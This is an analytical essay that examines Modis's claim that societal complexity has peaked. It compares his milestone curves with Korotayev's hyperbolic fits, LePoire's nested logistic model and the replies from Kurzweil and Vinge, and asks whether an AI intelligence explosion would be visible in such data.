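Modis looks for support in population figures. On his fit, world population growth peaked in 1997, and its bell curve runs about 25 years ahead of the complexity curve, which is roughly the time a newborn needs before contributing much to society. He does not regard this match as proof. He also notes that the lives of the baby boomers, whom he defines as people born between 1934 and 1972, straddle the complexity peak. This match is weaker still, because with a life expectancy of 80 years their lives span 1934 to 2052, a period that would include a peak in 1990 as well as one in 2015.

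Modis also uses the bell curve to argue that society should slow down. He believes that people thrive while complexity is rising and will probably do less well when it falls, so he recommends "flattening" the curve. He sees minimalism, slow living and the degrowth movement as possible early signs of this. He expects a flatter curve to last longer and also to yield more complexity in total, because a 1994 study he wrote with Alain Debecker found that less steep logistic curves tend to have a higher ceiling. But that study examined errors in fitting such curves. It suggests that a forecaster who underestimates the steepness will tend to overestimate the ceiling, and gives no reason to think that slowing a real process raises its limit.

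Modis is more cautious about the main claim in the 2026 preprint. He writes that societal complexity "may be at a historical peak" and calls the spacing of milestones a possible indicator. He says it "remains an open question" whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. But he reprints the 2025 fit to the major milestones, still expects the next one around 2050, and in one passage still refers to the curve's "inevitable descent".

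### Could the milestones reveal a singularity?

If someone in 2033 built the machine I. J. Good described, one better than people at every intellectual task, it would be one milestone on Modis's scale, equal in importance to the printing press. His 2022 article names AI among the achievements that might make up the 2033 milestone. The logistic forecast could therefore be right to the year even if an intelligence explosion began then.

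The method could detect the explosion only from later milestones, because the machine's own complexity value can't be calculated until the next milestone arrives. If breakthroughs then followed every year, the gaps between milestones would shrink and the complexity values would rise sharply, but only if the people compiling the lists entered the breakthroughs separately. Modis's clustering could easily merge a decade of rapid discoveries by machines into a single milestone, as it did in the 2025 data with 19 entries covering electricity, the telephone, the automobile, the aeroplane and the First World War.

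More direct evidence comes from AI research, where people disagree about whether a singularity has already begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disputed this in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argued that a language model cannot change itself while it runs, and that people have to start another training run to make it smarter. This is a sound objection to the idea of a single model rewriting itself, but Good's argument requires only that each generation of machines help to build the next.

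AI companies report different results on that point. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

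Tests of AI models show rapid progress, though not always acceleration. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering. The length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from seven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Neither trend translates directly into milestones, since a model can improve greatly without changing society as much as the Internet did.

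The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a change on that scale. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), it wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If the group is right and Modis counted this as a new milestone, the gap after 2023 would be four years. The 2023 AI milestone would then have a complexity of 0.25, more than six times the maximum of his 2025 curve. But he could instead include the event in the AI cluster he has already dated to 2023, which would leave his forecast of a next milestone around 2050 unchanged.

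## How other researchers have read the same milestones

Modis decides for himself what counts as a new milestone, so someone else's list is a useful check. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled one at almost the same time, without knowing of Modis's work. Andrey Korotayev, a social scientist at HSE University in Moscow, later fitted the same equation to both lists.

In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev recalls that he at first had serious doubts about both Modis's and Panov's lists, and many complaints about how the milestones were selected, described and dated. He changed his mind when two such different lists gave nearly the same curve. Modis and Panov had no sources in common. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and nine more were Russian translations. The lists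 also barely correspond for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan and Panov includes neither.

### A hyperbola with an end date

Korotayev reads one divided by the gap, which Modis calls complexity, as the number of milestones per year. For the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil used, the best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

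with t as the calendar year and an R² of 0.999. Panov's list gave 1.886 in place of 2.054, 2027 in place of 2029, and the same R² to three decimals. Roughly, the equation gives one milestone per century 200 years before the end date and one per millennium 2,000 years before it.

This is nearly the same curve as Modis's exponential. A gap is one divided by the rate, so

gap = (2029 − t) / 2.054

Each gap between milestones therefore takes up about 49% of the time left before 2029, and the next gap is shorter by a factor of 1.95. For Modis's exponential, which is also a hyperbola in calendar time, the figures are 53% and 2.13. The main difference is the end date, which determines when the milestones after the Internet should have come.

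| Milestone | Modis's exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola, counted from 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2012 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2020 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2024 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2028 |

Modis counted five missing milestones in 2022, but only two were due by then on the hyperbola. His next milestone, AI in 2023, came 11 years after the hyperbola's first date and 10 years before the first date on his own 2002 logistic curve, so the two curves were off by about the same amount. AI is close to 2024, the hyperbola's third date, but two other milestones should have come before it. Counting social media separately from the AI cluster would supply one of them.

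### How much the fit proves

An R² of 0.999 is less decisive than it sounds, because Modis's dates run from ten billion years ago to the 1990s, and on that scale even large errors barely lower it. One can calculate from the dates that individual gaps in his list take up between 34% and 75% of the time left, yet R² is still 0.999. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, gives a similar warning about a series of cosmic events after the Big Bang, which fits a hyperbola with an R² of 0.999996. Each event in that series comes so much later than the one before that the gap between them almost equals the later event's time since the Big Bang. One divided by the gap then has to follow one divided by time, whatever the events are. The lists of Modis and Panov show the same effect more weakly.

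The two lists are most alike in their last few milestones, which also helps explain why 2027 and 2029 are so close. Both have a milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s, and the end date depends almost entirely on these late milestones. Moving it from 2029 to 2045 would lengthen the time between the fall of Rome and the end date by 1%, but the time between the Internet and the end date by 47%. Panov himself, using a different technique on his own list, put the singularity in 2004.

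Independent sources also do not remove the bias toward recent events, because both men were looking back from about the year 2000. Korotayev, in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, considers a version of this objection based on the Weber–Fechner law, according to which people perceive differences in proportion rather than in absolute size. He accepts that biased perception can produce a hyperbola, but concludes that the pattern in the two lists comes mainly from a real acceleration.

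### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

His better evidence is world population, since nobody has to judge which people are important enough to count. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* in 1960 that population had followed a hyperbola since the year 1. The curve they fitted becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but they did not mean that population itself would. Korotayev uses a rounded version:

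population in millions = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

This gives 3.8 billion for 1970, which is close to the true figure, but 31 billion for 2020, which is about four times the actual number. Actual population fell below the curve in the early 1970s and has since looked increasingly like the slowing half of an S-curve.

Korotayev expects the milestones to depart from their hyperbolic trend, as population did about 50 years before the end date of its own trend. Growth is hyperbolic when it feeds on itself, because the more complex the system becomes, the sooner it makes its next jump. In his equation, when the rate of change doubles, that rate grows four times as fast. No physical system can continue like this up to the end date, when the rate would become infinite, so he takes the date as a sign that the trend is about to break.

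His energy figures suggest one reason for a break. In his data, the rate of milestones grew with the square root of world energy production, so doubling the rate took four times the energy. To stay on the hyperbola, the rate would have to reach 6.8 times its 1995 level by 2024, which would take about 46 times the energy.

Korotayev and Modis thus both expect a slowdown but disagree about when it began. Korotayev puts the turning point for population and economic growth at 1973, whereas Modis first put the peak for complexity at about 1990 and now puts it at about 2015. The milestones do not show Korotayev's break, because the hyperbola fits them up to the 1990s. Korotayev cites studies of economic growth and innovation as evidence of a slowdown. Nearly all of these predate the current AI boom, and several are by Modis.

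In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), the historian Akop Nazaretyan draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same kind of series, expecting a crucial global turning point around the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that the calculations do not support that date, since Panov's own result was 2004.

Population is only an analogy, and it could fail for AI. Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, which broke the loop in which more people produced more technology and technology supported more people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* suggested that machines could restore the loop. Once AI can do research as well as people, more machines would mean more researchers, and growth could return to the hyperbolic path. Korotayev's curve fits cannot rule this out, because they describe only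 the old loop.

### LePoire's nested phases

David LePoire, who edited a 2020 book on the subject with Korotayev, tries to combine the acceleration and the slowdown in one model. His *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* divides history into three phases by how information is stored. Life stored it in genes from about 5 billion years ago, humans in brains from 5 million years ago, and civilisation in writing from 5,000 years ago. Each phase contains about six smaller ones, each about 3.16 times shorter than the one before. Six such steps make a factor of 1,000, the ratio between the main phases.

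His equation for growth is

y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

where y is the share of its final level that development has reached, y′ is its rate of growth and k sets the speed. While y is small, the equation is almost y′ = ky², which produces a hyperbola. As y approaches 1, the factor (1 − y)² slows growth down. Growth is fastest at y = ½, so the model has the peak that Modis wants and the hyperbolic rise that Korotayev found.

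LePoire's model shows that the two are compatible, but it is poor evidence that a peak has arrived. His dates for the latest phases are 15,000, 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago, which are round numbers that follow the assumed factor, and he presents the scheme only as a possible way to organise the events. He also acknowledges that Modis's data could be the first half of a logistic or the approach to a singularity. His real example of nested S-curves is fundamental physics, where by his count discovery was fastest in the early twentieth century, but one field of science is weak evidence for a pattern in all of history.

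LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, suggests that resources help determine how close a civilisation gets to the singularity date before its progress slows. Without fossil fuels, for example, the slowdown might have come much earlier. If so, the date of the peak depends on energy supplies and technology, which Modis's fits leave out. LePoire also considers complexity too poorly defined to forecast, and asks about the rate of change instead. He expects progress to continue after the peak, with less stress from constant disruption.

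Modis also claims support from a 2011 article by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas. Grinin, in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, lists the article among the discussions of Kurzweil's singularity. This does not show that the article supports Modis, because a critic of Kurzweil's forecast need not accept a bell curve or a peak in our time.

### The S-curve argument and two replies

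The fullest direct exchange between Modis and believers in a singularity concerns his 2012 chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. In it, Modis tries to estimate how much growth remains once an exponential process becomes impressive, a point Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve. An exponential has no knee, since where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the chart, so Modis takes the word to mean the point at which growth begins to have a serious effect on society. He places it at 7% of the ceiling for American oil production, 8% for world population and about 12.5% for the number of transistors on a chip. These figures leave room for at most a 14-fold increase, which he considers too little for a singularity. In 2006 he had allowed for almost a hundredfold increase.

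These percentages are only as accurate as the ceilings, and one cannot determine the ceiling from the early part of an S-curve. For example, in the chapter Modis fits one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it stays below 10 billion up to 2100. He fits another to population since the time of Christ, and its ceiling is 1.75 trillion. He calls the second forecast far-fetched, but suggests that other S-curves might follow today's.

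He assumed the ceiling for transistors, expecting three more generations of chips after 2012 and a total increase of less than eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor from 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max from 2023 had 92 billion, about 30 times as many.

The book containing Modis's chapter also includes two replies, one by Kurzweil and one by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the technological singularity. Kurzweil complained that he did not hold the view Modis was attacking. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that another takes over when it reaches its limits, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He focused on calculations per second per dollar, which he said had grown for over a century and was still speeding up. He dismissed Modis's examples of car accidents, AIDS deaths and GDP as irrelevant because they are not information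 technologies.

Modis had anticipated part of this reply. He argued in the chapter that a series of small S-curves fits inside a larger one, which also levels off. The larger curve surely does level off eventually, but the dispute is about how much growth remains before then. Kurzweil estimated from the physics of computation that a trillions-fold improvement was still possible, compared with Modis's factor of 14. He added that software improves too. Computers solved one planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with better processors contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000.

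Kurzweil had already written in 2006 that his charts of key events show only that change has accelerated, and that nobody can validly extend their straight lines into the future, because the time axis is logarithmic. If he is right, the missing milestones are evidence against the exponential that Modis fitted, but barely affect a forecast based on the price of computing.

Vinge's shorter reply raised a more basic difficulty. He saw the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, so whether it happens depends on how much computing power and what software this requires, and whether progress will get that far. Progress can reach the required level before it levels off. To rule out a singularity with his S-curves, Modis would have to show that their ceiling lies below the required level, but he does not estimate that level. Vinge thought that, short of a catastrophe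 such as nuclear war, a future without a singularity "might be the most bizarre outcome of all".

### The reception of the 2022 paper

Both replies predate the formula C = dS/dt by ten years, and the 2022 paper has not prompted a comparable debate. A newsletter for professional futurists, AAI Foresight's *Tech Breakthroughs and Breakdowns; No Singularity; and more* (2022), announced the paper under the heading "Findings: No Singularity Imminent". The notice mostly repeats Modis's own description of the work, including a line from his email, without independent assessment. In his 2024 survey of the field, Korotayev cites Modis's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2020 but not the one on entropy, and his analysis does not depend on it.

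LePoire's earlier work comes closest to Modis's formula, C = dS/dt. In his nested model, LePoire links each faster phase to a greater flow of energy and says that society needs new forms of organisation to handle the faster production of entropy. He therefore treats organisation as a response to entropy production, whereas Modis equates complexity with the rate at which entropy grows. No independent test or adoption of the formula turned up, nor did any reply from AI safety researchers, though a full check of the paper's citations might find some.
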